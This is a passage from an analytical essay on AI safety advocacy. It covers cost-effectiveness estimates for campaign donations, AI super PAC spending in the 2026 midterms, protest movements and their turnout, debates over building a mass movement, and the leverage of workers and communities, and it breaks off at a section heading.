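The Center for AI Policy could offer Congress information, but it had no mass membership and no election fund. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers to get a federal permit for the most dangerous AI systems and would have created a new agency with emergency powers. Its staff promoted these ideas to congressional offices and brought university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI's risks. Congress did not adopt the bill, and the group closed in 2025, short of money.

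Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in a series of essays that spring that AI safety funders had their priorities backwards. He estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. He thought people already understood developers' bad incentives well enough, but that the field lacked the political effort to change them.

That ratio does not determine how additional money should be spent. Advocates need precise proposals, and the RAISE Act's narrow definition of an incident shows how much can depend on a few words. A clumsy advocate can also use up officials' goodwill on a bill that has no chance. American tax law lets charities lobby only to a limited extent and bars them from supporting candidates, so a foundation cannot simply spend its research budget on campaigns.

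The Center's record is consistent with both sides of the argument. Donors may have given it too little money, or it may have asked for more than Congress would consider. Its main request looks less extreme now that a bipartisan draft bill would let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release. But that draft came after the Hugging Face incident and months of improvised federal vetting, so it is weak evidence of what a better-funded lobby could have achieved in 2024.

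### The price of a seat in Congress

Advocates who cannot persuade current legislators can try to elect new ones. In October 2025, on the day Bores announced his run for Congress in Manhattan, Neyman published an estimate of what donating to the campaign would achieve.

The district is so Democratic that the primary decides who gets the seat. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes and put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 at 1.6%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, it falls below one point in one case out of 30. If Bores is among the top two in two-thirds of those close races and loses half of the ones he is in, his chance of losing by less than a point is 1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 1.1%. A more careful model gave Neyman 1.45%, which he raised to 1.6% because 1,000 votes is slightly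 more than one point.

In those cases, 1,000 extra votes would have changed the result. At $300 a vote, they would cost $300,000 and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or $187,500 a point. Neyman thought money given on launch day was worth 2.5 times as much as late money, because a large first-day total attracts endorsements. This lowered the price to $75,000 a point. He then took 10% off the value of a donation in case Bores's fundraising provoked his opponents to spend more, which raised the price to about $85,000 a point.

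Neyman's estimate of the benefit was much rougher. He judged that existential risk would be five percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made generally unwise ones. He attributed 10% of that difference to Congress and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might also do good in other ways, for instance by later joining the cabinet. These figures imply that electing Bores would lower existential risk by 0.02 percentage points (5% × 10% × 2% × 2), or 1 in 5,000.

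On these figures, $85,000 buys one hundredth of that benefit, or a 1 in 500,000 reduction in existential risk. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 would cost 50 times as much, or $4.25 million. One reader of the estimate had seen reductions of that size treated as a good bet at up to $100 million. A single donor who gave the legal maximum of $7,000 would have lowered the risk by about 1 in 6 million.

Michael Dickens, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of donations, rebuilt the election half of the calculation using ranges instead of single numbers. He found its structure very reasonable and $300 a vote plausible. But his middle 50% range for the price of one point ran from $36,000 to $380,000. By his reckoning, Neyman's own range for donations after launch day was $49,000 to $210,000. The price of a vote added the most uncertainty, because Dickens's middle 50% range for it spanned a factor of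 ten. He also suspected that the 10% allowance for rival spending was too low, though he had no evidence for a better number.

Dickens deferred estimating how a seat in Congress would affect existential risk, and the evidence for that half of the calculation is weaker. Researchers can estimate the price of a vote from past elections, but nobody has data that could show whether one new member would make Congress 2% better on AI or 0.2%. Neyman multiplied his inputs together, so an error in any of them produces a proportional error in his answer.

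| Assumptions | Cost of lowering existential risk by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Neyman's figures | $4.25 million |
| A vote costs $1,000 instead of $300 | $14.2 million |
| Bores makes Congress 0.2% better instead of 2% | $42.5 million |
| Both changes | $142 million |

The donation still meets the reader's $100 million threshold after either of these mistakes, but not after both. The price also leaves out the career risk to some donors. Political donations are public, and Neyman feared that the Trump administration would turn down job applicants who had given to Democrats. He advised a junior policy researcher who had never given to a candidate, and who might want a federal job, not to donate.

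### What happened to Bores

In November 2025 a super PAC network called Leading the Future, which wants light regulation of AI, named Alex Bores as its main target. Neyman argued in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (April 2026) that the network did not much care whether its attacks lowered Bores's chances. He reasoned that because Bores was the underdog, the network could expect to take credit for his defeat and scare other politicians away from AI safety. Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him national press coverage, and raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%.

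By then, though, a donation bought much less. Neyman estimated that $3,500 would win Bores about five votes, or $700 a vote, and raise his chances of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, raising his chances by one percentage point would cost nearly $350,000, about four times as much as on launch day. Late donations no longer helped Bores win endorsements, and outside groups had spent more than Neyman expected, so each additional advertisement changed fewer minds.

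Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, on 23 June 2026. With 85% of the vote counted, the Associated Press had Lasher ahead by 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher led by 4,284 votes in the election-night totals reported in Saltonstall and Seltz's *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (2026), well above the 1,000 votes in Neyman's model.

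*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that super PACs favouring AI regulation had spent $19 million supporting Bores, and that Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, put $10 million behind Lasher. This brought the outside money against Bores to $18 million, nearly as much as the money for him.

One loss is only weak evidence against a 20% forecast, because a candidate with a 20% chance loses four times out of five. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that Bores's chance was 20% or 5%. A loss was 80% likely in the first case and 95% likely in the second, so the result should lead that person to favour the 5% estimate by only 54 to 46. It would take many such forecasts to tell whether Neyman is overconfident. He also guessed that Bores would get 25% of the vote, which was too low.

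The result is more informative about the price of a vote. At $700 each, $19 million would have bought about 27,000 votes, three-quarters of Bores's election-night total. That share is implausible for a well-known legislator with union ties and plenty of free publicity. Much of the super PAC money probably bought votes at a far higher price, if it bought any. Neyman had warned in October that such money might be only a quarter as effective as early donations.

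Rival spending affects the model in two ways. Ads that opponents would have run anyway make each further vote more expensive, and spending provoked by a donation cancels part of its effect. If each dollar for Bores provokes b dollars against him, and an opposing dollar is k times as effective, 1 − bk of the donation's effect remains. Neyman's 10% allowance sets bk at 0.1. If bk were 0.5, his launch-day price before the allowance would double from $75,000 to $150,000 a point. If bk were 1, the opposing spending would cancel the donation's effect entirely. Bloomberg had announced $5 million by April and eventually gave twice that, but it is unclear whether he was responding to the money behind Bores.

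Safety advocates lost less than the result suggests, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and afterwards promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. The benefit of electing a candidate is how much more useful they would be than whoever would otherwise hold the seat. If Lasher turns out to be half as useful on AI as Bores would have been, Neyman's method implies that a Bores win would have been worth half as much and each unit of reduced risk would have cost twice as much.

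### Who paid for the midterms

Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Gage lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna.

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In February, Anthropic itself announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

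AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage gives a slightly lower total from another tracker, which attributes $27.9 million to groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million to groups that want more. So advocates of regulation outspent their opponents, although Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in the bank afterwards.

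Very little of this money went to close races in November. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly competitive ones. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

By spending on safe seats, a super PAC can gain a future lawmaker's goodwill and look successful. Fairshake is the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for Leading the Future. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A group can therefore advertise a win rate above 90% without having changed many results.

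### How the candidates did

The most widely quoted figures on the midterms combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. White (2026) counted $250 million from the two industries, but $170 million of it came from crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, published the morning after the election, reported that the industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. Most of that also came from crypto groups, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. The AI spending that White lists in the nine losing races totals only about $7 million.

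White's list of AI money in competitive races, some of it spent during the primaries, looks like this:

| Race | AI money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Marques lost |
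| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) and $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) and $600,000 against his opponent | Rutinel won |
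| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

These groups were on different sides. The money for Graham came from Leading the Future's network, while Public First backed Marques and Ricketts and opposed Rutinel's opponent. So an "AI loss" in such a list may be a loss for advocates of regulation.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it entered, by Gage's count. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The clearest winners were two smaller groups that attack candidates they consider too friendly to the AI industry. The Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions, targeted five candidates in the general election, and all five lost. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the other group, Tomorrow Together, won all six of its races.

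But Democrats did well almost everywhere. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they won both the House and the Senate, flipping at least seven Senate seats. Republicans lost eight of the nine races in the table, whichever AI group was involved. Public First's record is especially informative because the same network, with the same goals, won with Democrats and mostly lost with Republicans. A fair test of the money's effect would compare candidates who received it with similar candidates in the same party who did not.

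Polls differ on how important AI was to voters. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite one in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked only 29th. Both polls may be right, since a voter can call many issues major but rank most of them low. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), data centres shaped key races, and they may also have mattered more to voters than AI safety did.

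### Did the threat work?

Super PACs also spend money to influence politicians who are not on the ballot. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted legislators to know it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know they would have support.

The threat of a hostile advertising campaign deters legislators only if they believe the campaign would do enough damage. Suppose that sponsoring a safety bill raises a legislator's chance of re-election by one percentage point but brings a 10% risk of such a campaign. If the legislator thinks the campaign would lower that chance by 20 points, the expected loss is two points and the bill is not worth sponsoring. If the legislator has seen similar advertisements fail and thinks the campaign would lower it by only five points, the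 expected loss is half a point and sponsoring the bill makes sense.

In April, Neyman's contacts in Washington told him that advisers were warning members of Congress not to take pro-safety positions, for fear of Leading the Future. This is second-hand, and Neyman was raising money for Bores when he passed it on, but it is the best evidence that the threat worked for a while. Defeating Bores should have strengthened the threat.

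Later events suggest that it did not last. The day after the New York primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". Some Democrats began to attack candidates for receiving AI money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. One advertisement attacked Buckhout for having AI super PAC support. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep up this message, so its claim that the message wins elections needs more support than a count of advertisements. Still, campaigns paid for these advertisements themselves, presumably because they expected them to work.

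Both camps have an interest in how people remember the election. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which leaves out the defeats of Republicans it backed. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028. Altman, whose company's president helped fund that network, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The three federal proposals of early December suggest that Leading the Future has not scared off most members of Congress, although there is no way to count the bills that legislators were too afraid to write. Its threat may work better on obscure amendments, where a legislator would gain little public support by resisting.

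### Taking money from an AI company

Public First owes much of its strength to Anthropic, which would have to obey the laws the network supports. That is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but rules can also help a company if they cost its rivals more. White told WYSU that the contest between the two networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Voters may see little difference between the two sides. In his victory speech, Lasher mocked the interest that "two big AI companies" had taken in the seat and promised not to take his cues from either.

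Anthropic has stipulated that Public First Action cannot spend Anthropic's gifts on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because the gifts can free up other money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit plans to spend $10 million from other donors on lobbying. If Anthropic pays for the lobbying instead, the nonprofit can spend the $10 million on candidates without breaking the condition.

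Refusing the money would also have put the advocates of regulation at a disadvantage. Without rich backers, they could not have come close to matching what Leading the Future spent against Bores. An individual donor can give a candidate only $7,000 for a primary and general election together, so raising $8 million takes more than a thousand donors.

Anthropic's money is safest to accept for goals the company shares, such as mandatory safety tests, and riskiest where its interests differ from the public's. Advocates have little reason to expect the company's help if they want a complete halt to AI development, which Amodei opposes, or rules that would make Anthropic lose its lead. They will need money or supporters from elsewhere.

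## Protest and mass movements

Advocates need their own supporters if they want more than an AI company will pay for. Protest is one way to find those supporters and show politicians that they exist.

A march can lead to a law in several steps. Organisers recruit people, and the crowd attracts news coverage, which makes other people think about the issue. Politicians treat the crowd as a sign of how many voters care, since each marcher probably represents many who stayed at home. Finally, the marchers need to demand something that the politicians have the power to do. A march that asks a city council for a world treaty may change nothing, even if the crowd impresses everyone.

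### What studies of other movements have found

People often join a protest because someone they know is going. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, and compared 720 who went with 239 who withdrew. Both groups supported the cause, but those who went had more ties to other volunteers. AI protests look similar. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an essay about a San Francisco march in March 2026, reports that virtually everyone there knew someone else who was going, despite heavy leafleting.

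It is harder to tell whether protests change politics or merely happen where opinion is already changing. Rain helps to separate the two because it keeps people away from protests regardless of local opinion. In 2013 Andreas Madestam and colleagues used rain to study the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with places where rain had been equally likely but did not fall. In the dry places, rallies were bigger, Republicans received more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. An early version of the paper put the effect at seven to fourteen extra Republican votes per additional protester.

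The Tea Party may be unusual. The economists Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons examined 14 American protest movements from 2017 to 2022. The protests set off a lot of online activity but had almost no effect on political views or voting, except for the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020.

In an experiment published in 2017, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians made-up television reports of a demonstration and varied the protesters' behaviour. The politicians moved closest to the protesters' position when the crowd was large and its members agreed with each other.

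Violence by protesters can shift news coverage away from their cause. In a 2020 study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that non-violent protest drew attention to civil rights, especially when police or mobs attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and order. Rain kept people off the streets in some places after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, and Wasow used this variation to estimate that violent protests moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans that year. The evidence is mixed, however. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot.

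Studies of the radical flank effect are more encouraging for moderates. In 2022, Brent Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments on animal rights and climate change with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. In a British survey, 1,415 people answered questions before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, although the survey had no comparison group that missed the news.

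Only some of these findings apply to AI protests. The Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of marchers and a major party ready to adopt its demands, and AI protesters have neither. They also face little of the repression that helped civil rights protesters win sympathy. The findings about friends, crowd size and agreement are easier to apply because they depend less on the cause.

### Four groups and their demands

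PauseAI began in the Netherlands in May 2023. It wants a temporary worldwide halt to training the most powerful general AI models until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), two people attended the group's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI forbids members from doing anything illegal.

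Stop AI, founded in California in 2024, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people can. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

Stop the AI Race makes a narrower demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined one of its marches, admired this demand because executives could conceivably agree to it. The demand also fits the assurance game, in which a developer would rather pause than race as long as its rivals pause too. But if even one major company refuses to commit, the others remain free to continue.

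The group's organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had earlier spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a one-day protest puts no real pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come back every day and be "actually annoying". Hassabis accepted the idea of a conditional pause at Davos four months after a protest that had demanded it, as Stop The AI Race notes on its event page, but the timing does not show that the protest persuaded him.

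A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up the British group Pull the Plug in late 2025. Its *About Us* says the group is not against AI but wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions. A government could do this without waiting for other countries. But Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that earlier movements have made similar demands with little success.

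### How many people marched

| Date in 2026 | March | Reported counts | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | 100, 300, 500, "thousands" | About 300 at its peak |
| 21 March | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | "Dozens", 189 | Under 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco, to three AI companies | "Hundreds" | Hundreds |
| 17 September | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | About two dozen |
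| 19 November | San Francisco, outside Anthropic | More than 100 | A little over 100 |
| 21 November | London, PauseAI | "Hundreds", about 1,000 | Several hundred to 1,000 |
| 5 December | London, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | "Hundreds" | Hundreds |

Most of the crowd counts for the February march are consistent. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) describes a warm-up rally of 100 people before what was apparently the same march, where a speaker promised everyone a hot meal. In Olson's terms, the meal was an individual reward for joining. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers, which agrees with Transformer's estimate for the peak. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalls marching with "thousands", but the organisers'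 own figures rule that out.

Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of people at the starting point of the March protest, while the event page lists 189 as having gone. Such lists depend on registrations, so they can include people who stayed home and miss people who came without registering. In July, Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, saw hundreds march from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

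The November figures for London also overlap. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* ("Hundreds of activists in England call for tougher AI regulation") gives no exact number. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the crowd at around 1,000 and says PauseAI called it the group's largest rally. Mills and Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, both reported hundreds at the other London march two weeks later.

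The day of the week explains much of the apparent drop in turnout at San Francisco protests after July. All the larger marches were on Saturdays. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people on a Thursday morning, and the November protest outside Anthropic was also on a Thursday.

In London the trend is clearly upward. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster. At that rate, a march of 300 people in February would have grown to about 710 by 21 November, which fits the reported counts. But getting from 1,000 to a million takes ten more doublings, or almost six years. Very small groups can also double easily, because each member needs to bring only one friend.

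One campaign tries to overcome people's reluctance to join a tiny protest by asking readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. As with Freiman's contract for donors, nobody has to follow through unless enough people sign. At one point in 2026, a little over 1,000 people had signed.

### Many supporters, few votes

Many people want AI regulated, even though marches have been small. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. An NBC News poll in early 2026 found that American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

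But these polls do not measure how important people think AI is compared with other issues. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The Blue Rose poll that ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues suggests that this was still broadly true in America in 2026.

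A politician can lose votes by taking the popular side of an issue if the other side is more likely to vote on it. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters and 72% of them want AI regulation. If 1% of those supporters and 4% of the other 28,000 voters would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backs regulation gains 720 votes and loses 1,120. A campaign that raised the supporters' share from 1% to 2% would turn that net loss of 400 votes into a net gain of 320 without changing anybody's opinion of AI. Raising that share is the most useful thing protest could do. Polls that show large majorities for regulation are a poor guide to what legislators will pass, because they don't show how many people would change their vote over it.

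### Jobs, children or extinction

To explore which message would raise salience most, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant saw each message about three times, and the researchers used the choices to calculate the messages' relative strength.

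Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. According to the study's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

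Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They point out that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

The study's method limits what campaigners can learn from it. Participants had to rank the messages, so one theme would have come last even if all six had moved people strongly. The study also didn't test whether the messages led anyone to sign a petition or call a politician. With only three messages per theme, one poorly worded message can lower a theme's ranking, as happened with mental health. In focus groups, people said they cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own job with political action, because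 they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Messages about children may therefore be the safer choice, and their results also varied least with wording.

Events in September 2026 complicate the result. An Anthropic researcher estimated a more than 10% risk of human extinction within ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), and newspapers carried stories about AI agents hacking companies. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Fear of extinction evidently can recruit people when the warning comes from inside the industry and a real incident makes it vivid. But signing up is easy, and if 20,000 people joined and 1,000 marched in November, at most one recruit in 20 turned up.

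### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argues that advocates who try to turn public unease about AI into a movement will do more harm than good. People join movements for specific demands, he says, and feel betrayed when the leaders change them. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union could unite very different people because its demand stayed the same, but AI policy has to keep changing because the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would have been defending an unworkable demand by the time he wrote.

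Movements can change course more easily when everyone can see whether they are succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths. Campaigners trying to reduce the risk of extinction have no similar measure of progress. Leicht warns that their supporters may celebrate a false victory, such as a company's decision to keep its strongest models for internal use.

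Other causes can easily take over a movement that lacks clear demands or visible progress. Leicht expects that most members would join because of hostility to big companies, environmental worries or other grievances, which would then set the movement's direction. Politicians might respond with rules that satisfy the members but do little about catastrophic risk.

Leicht's last worry is that organised support looks artificial. Politicians care about a crowd of 5,000 because they think it reflects a much wider public mood. If they learn that donors organised the crowd, they may dismiss that wider mood too, even if it is genuine. Leicht attributes the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws partly to the belief that opposition to it was spontaneous. He also accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart, which is difficult if they share donors and the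 label "AI safety".

Leicht would prefer organisations that speak for a particular group, such as young people, artists or workers, and campaign on that group's own problems.

### McCoy, Elmore and the record since

Alex McCoy wants the broad alliance that Leicht fears. He told Transformer that organisers should put the people AI hurts most at the centre because they will fight hardest. In his view, a small, unaccountable group of investors and executives is behind job losses, surveillance, harm to children and data centres. He thinks people who worry about extinction have the same opponents and should join the alliance. He said that talk of extinction among rich technologists would not bring hundreds of people to a protest.

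Holly Elmore made an earlier argument for public campaigning in a 2023 essay, *The case for AI safety advocacy to the public*. Elmore thought that such campaigning was neglected, that outside pressure would make insiders' moderate proposals easier to accept, and that people could understand a call for a pause without technical training. PauseAI's American branch, which Elmore leads, welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solution. Its demands are therefore narrow although its membership is broad, whereas McCoy's alliance would also have broad demands.

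Since then, the demands in San Francisco have changed much as Leicht predicted. In March, protesters wanted executives to promise a conditional pause. In September, after Amodei and Altman had asked governments to step in, Trazzi called a march to ask the mayor to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reports that by November the protesters outside Anthropic wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. But in London, PauseAI has asked for much the same thing for three years and has grown. Unlike a technical threshold, "Pause until it's safe" does not go out of date, which supports Elmore's choice of message.

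Leicht's warning about false victories also seems right. Anthropic's pause on releases sounds like what the protesters wanted, but the company can still train models.

The evidence of capture by other causes is mixed. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc on 5 December. Its long list of grievances includes misinformation, copyright and data centres but not extinction. But PauseAI had held a separate march two weeks earlier, with its own demand. The two groups marched together in February but have not merged, so each can still speak for its own members.

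In September, Eastman (2026) claimed on a conservative blog, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, that the protest movement was artificial. There is little sign that legislators agreed. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that same month that more than 70 British parliamentarians wanted international safeguards on superintelligence. They had called for these before the Downing Street protest of 15 September, so that protest did not persuade them.

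McCoy was wrong about turnout. Hundreds of people marched for a pause in July and November, and the broader march in December was probably no larger than PauseAI's. His argument about votes is stronger, because local opponents of data centres have won almost everywhere they have had a ballot. But these opponents are also the kind of narrow group that Leicht recommends, and they won without adopting a general programme on AI. Separate groups that co-operate when their demands overlap seem more promising than either one big movement or none.

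Elmore hoped that outside pressure would widen the range of acceptable policies, and the range has since widened. A slowdown was a fringe demand in 2023, but in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed one. The speed of AI progress and the Hugging Face incident explain this change better than marches by a few hundred people do. PauseAI's main achievement may be that it already had an organisation and a simple demand when frightened people went looking for them.

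### Violence

Between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days they also arrested two people over shots fired at the house. Those two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect, and police released them while the investigation continued.

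The first suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Many people on social media, with no visible link to AI safety, praised the attack.

Transformer argues that organising makes such attacks less likely because it gives angry people something useful to do. It cites the climate movement, which spent decades telling the public that the stakes were existential without provoking a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. But a person who sincerely believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified, and careless language makes that conclusion easier to reach. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he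 said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

One attack cannot settle this dispute. The suspect's 34 messages in two years suggest a loose tie to PauseAI, so the case doesn't show that the group radicalised him or that real involvement would have restrained him. To settle it, researchers would need to compare the rate of violence among members with the rate among equally alarmed people who never joined a group, and nobody has those figures.

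Organised groups can at least notice a dangerous member. In late 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders, who had punched a colleague, according to one of its leaders. When the founder disappeared days later, the group feared an attack and warned OpenAI and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack took place.

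## Pressure from workers and local communities

Some workers and communities can withhold something an AI company needs. This gives them a stronger kind of influence than protesters outside its office, who can embarrass the company but don't stop its staff from going to work. Their power depends largely on how easily the company can replace what they withhold.

| What companies need | Who can withhold it | How replaceable it is | What a refusal costs |
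|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled research | Engineers and researchers | Hard to replace quickly, but less so as AI does more of the work | Delay, and staff lost to rivals |
| Creative work | Writers, actors and other artists | New scripts and performances are hard to replace; old ones may already be training data | Halted productions for studios, much less for AI developers |
| Land and permits | Councils, counties and voters | Another town may say yes | Planning costs and delay |
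| Electricity | Utilities and state regulators | Slow to replace, though some developers build their own power plants | A smaller or later data centre |

Suppose a strike would last 60 days and cost a company $2 million a day, or $120 million in all. If meeting the union's demands would cost $50 million, the company does better to settle. But if it could replace three-quarters of the strikers' work, the strike would cost only $30 million and the company would do better to hold out, even if the strikers were just as angry.

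### Google's military contracts

In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

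The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and Maven continued. In February 2025 Google also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Google's employees had less success opposing Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Hundreds of workers signed letters and demonstrated. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices and kept the contract. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) reports that the contract bars the companies from cutting off service in response to boycott pressure. Google would therefore have had to break the contract to meet the employees' demands, whereas it could end its part in Maven by letting a contract expire.

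### What 43 disputes have in common

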